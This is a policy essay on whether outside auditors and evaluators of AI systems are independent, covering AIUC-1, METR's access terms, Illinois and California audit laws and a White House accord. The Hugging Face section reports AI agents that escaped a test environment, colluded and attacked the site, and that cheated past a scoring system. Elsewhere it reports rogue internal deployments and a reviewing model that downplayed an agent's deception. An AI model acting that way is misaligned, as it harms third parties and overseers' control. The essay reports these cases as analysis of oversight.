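Companies that want the AIUC-1 certificate also help to shape the standard. UiPath, an automation company, became a founding contributor (TechIntelPro, *UiPath becomes founding contributor to AIUC-1 security standard*) and later earned the certificate (BriefGlance, *UiPath Sets AI Security Bar with First-of-its-Kind Agent Certification*). KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had its own AI system certified and is joining the consortium that advises on the standard. KPMG describes the consortium as more than 250 security leaders from large companies. Many of them buy AI agents, which gives them a reason to want strict rules, and people who build agents know where the weaknesses are. Letting companies shape a standard they want to be certified against is still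 risky, and Verra ran a similar risk with C-Quest's cookstove methodology.

Much of the praise for AIUC-1 comes from people who take part in it. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* calls the standard the closest thing yet to a SOC 2 for AI agents, and its author discloses that he has joined the consortium. By contrast, arc42's *AIUC-1*, on a website about software quality, cautions that a single small company drives the standard commercially.

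AIUC could answer some of these doubts by publishing how many applicants fail, how much of the insured risk it keeps, and how claims compare with test results. The Cloud Security Alliance is listing the certificates in its public registry, which makes them easier to check and guards against forgery. Lovable, which left Delve after the leak, is now listed as certified against AIUC-1. Its customers can look up the certificate, but they will still have to trust AIUC and its auditors about what the tests found.

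## Outside evaluators of frontier AI models: who pays them and what they may see

Many of the AI agents that companies sell run on models from a few frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A small group of outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, the firm Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests those models, sometimes before release. METR takes no payment from developers, so it doesn't have a certifier's usual reason to go easy on clients. But it needs developers' permission to test an unreleased model, and they can attach conditions.

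### Who funds the evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds provide most of its money, according to METR. It also receives some from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses funding from frontier developers and donations from their employees. Money does not seem to be its main difficulty, since it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

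METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute does not need fees from developers. However, it is not a regulator, and it tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them. Ministers who want those companies to invest in Britain may also want to stay on good terms with them.

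Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, is a firm and has to earn money. Any developer that buys its evaluations is paying the firm that judges its models, just as a farm pays the organic certifier that inspects it.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

Developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside evaluations. Their co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate frontier models. METR has described some of its own contracts, which have changed considerably in a short time.

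In October 2025 METR (2025) published a review of OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could make its gpt-oss-120b model dangerous by retraining it. OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations METR could make, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for "review and approval". OpenAI could therefore have blocked the review. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

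The terms were better in early 2026, when METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the text in which those models reason before acting, and answered questions about how it monitors them. The companies could remove their own confidential information from the public report but had no right to approve the rest. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

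Each company could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone. Suppose ten companies join an exercise and three of them have serious problems. If two of the three leave, the report will show problems at one company in eight instead of three in ten. Readers of METR's report cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this gave it a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. One reader commented under the report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

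That comment fits the reputation model. METR would lose no fee by offending a developer, but it could lose access that no one else can provide. A Gujarat auditor who lost one factory could look for another among hundreds, while METR's exercise covered four companies, so a quarrel with one could have removed a quarter of them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that it was responsible. It then asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. On 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

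The investigators agreed with OpenAI on the seven questions they could ask. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed, which could shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The investigators did find that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating.

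Several other questions were out of scope:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how their behaviour arose in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies worked.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the start date as 7 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read do date from then or later.

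Some of the most awkward facts for OpenAI fell outside these limits. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that one of its teams had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a test of the agents, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. It says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to check them.

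They could not check OpenAI's reassurances either. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may well be right, but it comes from the company whose monitoring at the time failed to give that warning.

#### What the investigators saw

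OpenAI first offered two days at its offices. It invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total, after they raised questions about the data. At first they had about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records chosen by a simpler and broader search, which partly overlapped with the first set. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length.

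Wijk and colleagues checked whether these records were complete by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the record of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their data covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant message traffic. The check offers some protection against a hand-picked file, such as accreditors could once send to the Department of Education, but the protection is incomplete because OpenAI had supplied the messages too.

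The investigators had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the agents had done, but could not test whether the same model behaved better with different instructions.

#### What they could say

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe in general the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without an agreed explanation, and they said it had not. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages. OpenAI's feedback on the draft led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators did not see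 OpenAI's report before it came out.

In a footnote, they also acknowledged that if their report made OpenAI regret inviting them, other developers might keep outsiders away from the next incident. They wrote that this possibility influenced their judgment calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI's announcement calls the work an "independent investigation", but some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another thought the report was much better than having only the company's version.

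OpenAI's right to redact was less damaging than it sounds, because the investigators could have announced that it had cut something important. OpenAI's control over the questions and dates was harder to offset, because a list of what the investigators had not examined would not show what they would have found.

#### The free credits and the model that did the analysis

METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models over six days. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) makes these credits its central example of an evaluator relying on a developer.

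The amount is under 0.6 per cent of the $71 million in commitments that METR reported that month, so METR could probably have paid the bill. But no payment would have guaranteed the other help OpenAI provided. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit on its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and lifted safety filters that had interfered with the analysis of records about hacking.

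Three people had six days to get through 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They could not read all the records themselves, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When they asked for a second review, it suggested that the first had overstated the matter. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out.

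A human reviewer close to the people under investigation would have to step aside, but the investigators could not easily replace GPT-5.6 Sol. Another developer's model might have been less sympathetic, but using it would normally have required sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own computers, though it might have been less capable. At a minimum, a second model could have reread a sample of the records as a check.

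### Time, secrecy and staff

Developers also control how much time evaluators get. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days, which would have left them with the smaller set of records. It then chose to allow more visits, which led them to revise their report substantially. A developer preparing to release a model has more reason to hurry, because each extra week of testing may delay its sales.

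Evaluators must also often take a developer's word. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. Asking was sensible because only OpenAI knew some of the answers, but METR might have had no way to find out if the company had been mistaken or careless.

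Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers could hardly share unreleased models without such rules. But the rules also mean that few of METR's own staff can question the work, and that outsiders may never hear of an evaluation that a developer stopped halfway.

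Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR must hire people who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies and so competes with those companies directly. Such hires help METR understand complicated safety arguments, but some may be reluctant to offend a possible future employer. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees does not address this reluctance, and requiring evaluators to wait before joining a developer might deter the people METR most needs.

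### Evaluations and certificates

Unlike a certifier, an evaluator only reports what a model did in particular tests and leaves others to decide whether that is acceptable. METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, has no pass mark. It is an estimate of the longest task a model can complete with a given probability, such as 50 per cent, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert.

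METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute publish findings about models without certifying them. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" and acknowledged that people had been confused about this. Brundage and colleagues, who want proper audits, place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

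METR came closer to a verdict in some recent work, when it read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. METR was commenting on Anthropic's argument about its own models. It had set no requirements for Anthropic to meet and issued no certificate that it could later suspend, though a customer might take its agreement as a pass.

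Where a pass mark exists, the developer may have set it. In the gpt-oss review, the thresholds for a dangerous model came from OpenAI's own safety policy. METR sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its internal safety group, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the model.

These evaluators do not sell passes, so a developer cannot shop among them for the easiest one. It can still choose which evaluator to invite, or invite none, whereas Gujarat's factories had to hire an auditor. The distinction between evaluators and certifiers may become less clear, since California's legislature passed a bill in August 2026 that would have the state certify independent organisations that test AI models.

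### Findings that developers would not have chosen

A captured evaluator would be expected to publish little that embarrassed the companies it depended on. METR has published quite a lot:

- In the four-company assessment, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these hard to shut down.
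- A METR researcher spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found "several novel vulnerabilities", according to METR. An Anthropic employee had proposed the work.
- In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR reported many cases of the model cheating, although it thought the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming.

The Hugging Face report was also critical. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway.

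The report also explained the attack differently than OpenAI had. OpenAI described agents looking up solutions online as a primary cause, though it added that many were preoccupied with how the test would be scored. According to the investigators, the agents already had a way to produce the answers, so most of their effort went into getting their cheating past the scoring system. That reflects worse on the models than a search for answers would have, and an evaluator that wanted only to please OpenAI could have left the company's account unchallenged.

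The UK AI Security Institute has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own security tests.

These cases are good evidence that METR is not captured in the way critics believed ACICS was, but weaker evidence that it can publish whatever it finds. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before METR became involved, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet, and inviting outsiders probably helped OpenAI's reputation. A harder test would be a serious problem that the company wanted to hide and nobody outside it knew about. Under the terms of the four-company assessment, a company in that position could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal.

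The companies that stayed risked little from being compared with one another, because METR avoided such comparisons. A customer therefore cannot easily use METR's conclusion about rogue deployments to choose the safest of the four.

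## Laws that require or license AI audits

METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, but a 2026 Illinois law requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. California passed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The White House obtained a voluntary promise from six companies. Two members of Congress have drafted a bill that would require audits and license the auditors.

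California and the draft federal bill both use the term independent verification organization (IVO). In California it means an AI auditor whose expertise the state has formally recognised.

| | Who must hire an auditor | Who may audit | Who pays | Who can remove an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers, yearly from January 2028 | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer | No public body |
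| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody | Any auditor, but only those the state approves are IVOs | Usually the party under assessment | A state agency can suspend or end IVO status |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody | Only registered auditors from January 2029, for audits tied to state law | Usually the party under audit | The same agency, but the accountancy board deals with accountants |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Not defined | The company | No public body |
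| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | IVOs with a federal licence | The developer hires the IVO | A federal centre |

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Illinois was the third state to pass a broad safety law for frontier developers, after California and New York. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the compulsory audit as the Illinois law's most notable addition to the template the three states share.

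The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

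The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed its framework, and whether it has met related duties such as reporting on new models. But the developer writes the framework and chooses the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A developer with a weak framework could follow it and get a good report, just as a company with poor procedures can under ISO/IEC 42001. Developers also have a reason to promise little, because breaking their own framework can cost them up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

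The auditor must look beyond paperwork and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework.

#### Conflicts of interest

Three terms in the Act deal with the auditor's independence:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.
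- The auditor's report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and explain how the firm manages conflicts.

The Act does not define a financial interest. Owning shares in the developer clearly counts, but a large consulting contract or free use of the developer's models, such as through the credits OpenAI gave METR, might not.

Like the law on organic certifiers, the Act prohibits outright payments for a favourable result but allows the ordinary fee, so an auditor can still hope that a lenient report will bring next year's contract. The developer may change auditors every year without explaining why, or keep the same one indefinitely. The Act also does not bar an auditor's staff from going to work for the developer.

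The small number of clients makes this worse. If eight developers divided their audits equally among four firms, each firm would have two clients and could lose half its income from these audits by upsetting one client.

#### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

Auditors get better access under the Act than METR and Redwood had in the Hugging Face investigation. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. But the Act, not the developer, sets the questions.

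The report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. It must also state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material failures and recommend improvements. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

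The developer redacts the report itself. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It may withhold the same material when the state asks to see the report, so officials may read much the same version as the public. The Act does not provide for back-checks. Gujarat's regulator knew which auditors to trust, but Illinois officials would find that hard to learn from redacted reports.

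Developers must be audited, but they do not need a favourable report to comply with the law or stay in business. But the attorney general may learn from a bad report that a developer has broken its framework, so developers have some reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The largest fine is only 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the Act covers, and bad publicity would probably worry developers more.

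The Act penalises developers. An auditor that signed a false report might face a fraud case, or lose its professional licence if it had one, but the Act does not let any official bar it from auditing other developers.

### California's independent verification organizations

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what it will expect of them, and when it will suspend or remove them. The agency might not name the first IVOs until later, since the deadline covers only these rules.

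An auditor that applies has to show its qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods it will use. This suits a field in which tests go out of date quickly, because the state does not have to write them into law. But two IVOs could test the same model in very different ways, and a developer could choose the one whose tests its model was likely to pass, much as carbon project developers could choose the methodology that gave them the most credits.

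An IVO may take fees from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the fee must not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is free from its client's control and whether its financial relationships affect its judgment. The IVO reports any relevant changes in its funding once a year.

A fee set at "market rates" doesn't guarantee a proper audit, and in Gujarat it did not cover one. If developers look for the cheapest IVO, the market rate for AI audits could also fall below the cost of thorough testing.

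The agency can act against an IVO for misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses or failure to follow appropriate standards. That gives California a power over auditors that Illinois lacks. But SB 813 does not require auditors to be IVOs, so an auditor that lost IVO status could keep selling audits under that law.

The June version of the bill was more ambitious. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), it would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that went substantially further. IVOs would have specialised in judging the systems that went further. The final law has no commission and no such standards. Instead, the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

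### Legal protection for certified developers

The 2025 version of SB 813 offered certified developers legal protection in lawsuits over harm. The final law offers much less. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a court can consider the audit and still find against the developer.

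Legal protection would make a certificate valuable even if the audit behind it were poor. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages. If a certificate blocked 80 per cent of those claims, it would be worth $40 million a year. A developer that expected to fail a strict audit could gain up to that much by finding a lenient auditor, just as access to federal student aid gives weak colleges a reason to seek a lenient accreditor. If the audit only persuaded some juries and reduced damages by 10 per cent, the certificate would be worth $5 million a year.

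Banning fees that depend on the result would not have removed this incentive, because a developer could still pay a standard fee and choose the IVO least likely to find a fault.

Legal protection for developers would also have shifted the losses from bad audits to injured people, who had no part in choosing the auditor, while a lenient auditor might have lost nothing.

There was a serious argument for giving audited developers legal protection. SB 813 is voluntary, and developers need some reason to pay for an audit that might find problems. Under the final law, they may worry that an injured person's lawyers will obtain an unfavourable report and use it against them. Some of the more careful developers may avoid that risk by not commissioning a strict audit.

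But lawsuits may also help to expose lenient auditors. An injured person's lawyer has a strong reason to show that an audit was careless and can hire an expert to repeat the tests. Complete protection could have ended many cases before anyone examined the audit.

The June version fell between the two, offering no legal protection but letting developers show that they exceeded the minimum. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised this as a credible way for better companies to distinguish themselves. It would also have given weaker companies a reason to seek the same mark, as in Strausz's model. Under the final law, IVO status belongs to the auditor, and the state does not endorse any AI system. A developer might still advertise that an IVO had examined its model and let customers assume the model was safe.

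### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which became law on the same day as SB 813, requires anyone who offers or carries out a "covered AI audit" to be registered from 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Government Operations Agency must publish a register of auditors by that date. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

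Registration is easier to get than IVO status. The auditor supplies its name, contact details, a description of up to 500 words, the standards it uses and any accreditation it holds. It must also explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The law requires registered auditors to use competent staff but does not require the agency to test that competence before registration.

Louisiana's registration form gave degree mills something official to advertise. California guards against the same problem with auditors by requiring the agency's website to state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. But it also requires auditors to show their registration numbers in advertisements, and a customer who sees the number may not visit the website.

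Unlike Louisiana's form, the register comes with rules of conduct. An auditor may not:

- audit a company if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- evaluate work that it substantially designed or operated for the client;
- stop its staff from reporting violations to the authorities, or punish them for doing so.

The protection for staff who prepare reports is useful because they are well placed to notice if a firm issues the same report to every client. Auditors must also keep the evidence for their findings for at least ten years, which could help in a lawsuit.

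The agency may investigate after receiving a report of misconduct, and can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law does not provide for routine back-checks. A company pleased with a lenient audit is unlikely to complain, so the agency will depend on employees, rivals and journalists for reports. USDA received two complaints about Randy Constant's grain and failed to stop him, so a reporting system also needs staff who will pursue the reports.

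Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from the register's rules on independence and the contents of reports. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but it relies on professional discipline, which had not stopped the "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports that the accountants' own institute warned about.

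#### Moving between auditor and client

An earlier version of AB 1405 had stricter employment rules. It barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after finishing its audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit, so they may apply as soon as it ends. It also narrows the 12-month rule for people who used to work for the client, which now applies only if the person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it.

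The narrower rule makes recruitment easier, which matters because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Someone who used to work for a developer on an unrelated product probably poses little risk. The case for keeping the bar on later employment was stronger, because an auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to please that client long before they discuss a job.

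### The year without a register

Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, but California's register need not exist until January 2029. For up to a year, developers will choose auditors for compulsory reports without a state list. California may name some IVOs earlier, but it does not have to.

The original AB 1405 would have opened the register by January 2027, a year before the Illinois audits. Legislators moved the date to 2029, a year after the audits.

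California could not have policed the Illinois audits in either case. "State law" in a California statute most likely means California law, so an auditor checking compliance with the Illinois Act would probably not have to register. But an Illinois official could still have used the register to look up whether a firm had registered, which standards it used and whether California had removed it. Without it, the official will have little to go on except the auditor's own account of its methods and conflicts of interest.

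The delay also gives the first auditors an advantage. The Illinois Act requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and firms that audit in 2028 will have more of that experience by 2029. If some of them are lenient, the most experienced applicants for California's register may also be the ones the state has most reason to examine.

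California's own laws may create little work for registered auditors at first. When the Assembly committee analysed SB 813 in July 2026, the state had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits. Earlier versions of its laws on frontier developers and companion chatbots included one, but legislators removed it before passing them. Two other chatbot bills that would require yearly audits were still before the legislature that month.

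### Do AI audit standards exist?

Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby TechNet, opposed AB 1405 partly because they thought AI auditing was not ready. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, they called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complicated audits. The committee's staff largely accepted this as an explanation for why earlier bills had failed. They thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and how.

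The Illinois Act supports the objection. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed rules that define those terms, but nobody has agreed on equivalent rules for catastrophic risks from AI, and neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 provides them. Two competent auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work, and it would be hard to prove that the one who did less had broken the rules.

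The objection is weaker for the narrower question that Illinois auditors must answer. They can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, even without an agreed definition of a safe model, if they have access to the records and are willing to report what they find. The committee noted that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Act, which is likely to cover both companies.

California's business groups also opposed the attempt to supply the missing standards. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could know enough about AI in health care, finance, transport and every other field. It preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet feared that each state would write its own rules, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. These concerns are reasonable, but acting on both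 would mean waiting for standards that may take years to write, while developers release new models every few months.

Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to find out what works was to build a testing system and learn from it. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and for the power to block a model's release. Waiting for complete standards is risky because auditors gain experience only by auditing. A cautious first step would be to require audits and let the state see the full reports, so that it could learn which methods found problems.

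### Federal licences and Europe's notified bodies

The Great American AI Act would give a federal regulator that kind of access. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Obernolte's office posted the text on his website as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

According to the California committee's summary, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and discipline those that broke them. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO for an audit twice a year. The centre would receive the audit results and publish summaries, and could refer problems to the attorney general.

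A regulator that reads every audit can compare firms and could notice that one IVO never found a fault or used the same wording for every client, as the leaked Delve reports did. Developers would still choose their IVOs, however, so the regulator would have to catch lenient firms while clients were rewarding them with business.

If Congress passed the bill, it might also replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer follow federal rules instead of state ones if the state finds them substantially equivalent or stricter, including on audits. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also be breaking Illinois law. Developers would avoid paying for the same audit twice, but the quality of Illinois's audits would depend on how carefully the state compares the two sets of rules.

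The European Union's AI Act relies on notified bodies, a system taken from older product safety law. A notified body is a certifier, usually a private company, that a national authority has approved. Some high-risk AI systems, such as those built into certain medical devices, need a notified body's certificate before they go on sale, but many others need only the developer's own assessment. The developer generally chooses and pays the notified body. The national authority can remove a bad auditor by withdrawing its approval, a power Illinois does not have.

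### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors well before any of the American laws require it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The two-page text describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

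1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Letting an auditor report to independent directors is still useful, because the managers whose work the auditor criticises have less control over what happens to its findings.

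Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but she is right about the omission. Under the accord, an auditor could assess a company's controls after helping to design them. AB 1405 would forbid that in a covered audit.

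Under deadlines the White House published on 3 December, each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could be in place a month before the standards it is supposed to check. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

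The industry may also write the rules for these audits. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the administration's AI task force, may let companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on the people who know the models best, but it would also let the audited companies decide what counts as passing, whereas SB 813's working groups must include outside safety experts.

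By the time Illinois requires audits, the auditors that the six companies choose this month will have had a year's experience with frontier developers, which will help them show the competence the Illinois Act demands. The developers will also have had that year to learn which auditors are strict.

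## Proposals to keep AI auditors independent

The Illinois Act and the White House accord both leave developers to choose and pay their auditors. To keep those auditors honest, some groups have proposed taking the choice or the payment away from developers. Others would leave both with developers and supervise the auditors more closely.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The most direct proposal comes from Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists. They object that AI safety claims depend on tests run by developers or by firms the developers chose. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms against minimum standards and assign them to developers. It would fund the firms, including new ones, with fees from developers who opted in.

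The Gujarat trial tested a similar arrangement with good results, but factories there had to be audited. If the fee is optional, a developer can stay out if it expects a bad report, or stop paying if it dislikes the report it gets. The clearinghouse would then depend on keeping developers content, much as Verra depends on issuing credits. A compulsory fee would solve this, but Congress would have to impose it.

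Finding skilled auditors would probably be harder than raising the money, which is why Garcia and Siegel Singh want to help new firms start. If a thorough audit cost $10 million and eight developers each had one a year, the fund would need $80 million a year, slightly more than the commitments METR reported from six months of fundraising.

The clearinghouse would also need protection from politicians. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They therefore want private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. A federal clearinghouse would face some of the same pressure, and an administration could steer a friendly auditor towards a favoured company or a hostile one towards a critic. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would make this harder.

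### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) published its own plan in June, addressed mainly to the US government. Large developers would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would see the developer's latest risk report unredacted, test the developer's most capable models and ask questions, which the developer would have to answer reasonably.

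The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's risk assessment and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. It would have to protect confidential information, but the developer generally could not restrict anything else the evaluator published, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. These terms are much stronger than those METR and Redwood had in the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic also suggests that a government agency could act if an evaluator had too little time or access, for example by fining the developer or banning it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem.

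A ban on financial interests does not clearly bar evaluators from accepting ordinary fees from developers. For that problem, Anthropic suggests government money or a common industry fund, and waiting periods before evaluators take jobs with developers. It also proposes that agencies reduce the risk of "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. These ratings would cost little to produce, but an evaluator can reason well in public from evidence that a developer has selected. Ratings would be more informative if they also drew on repeat tests.

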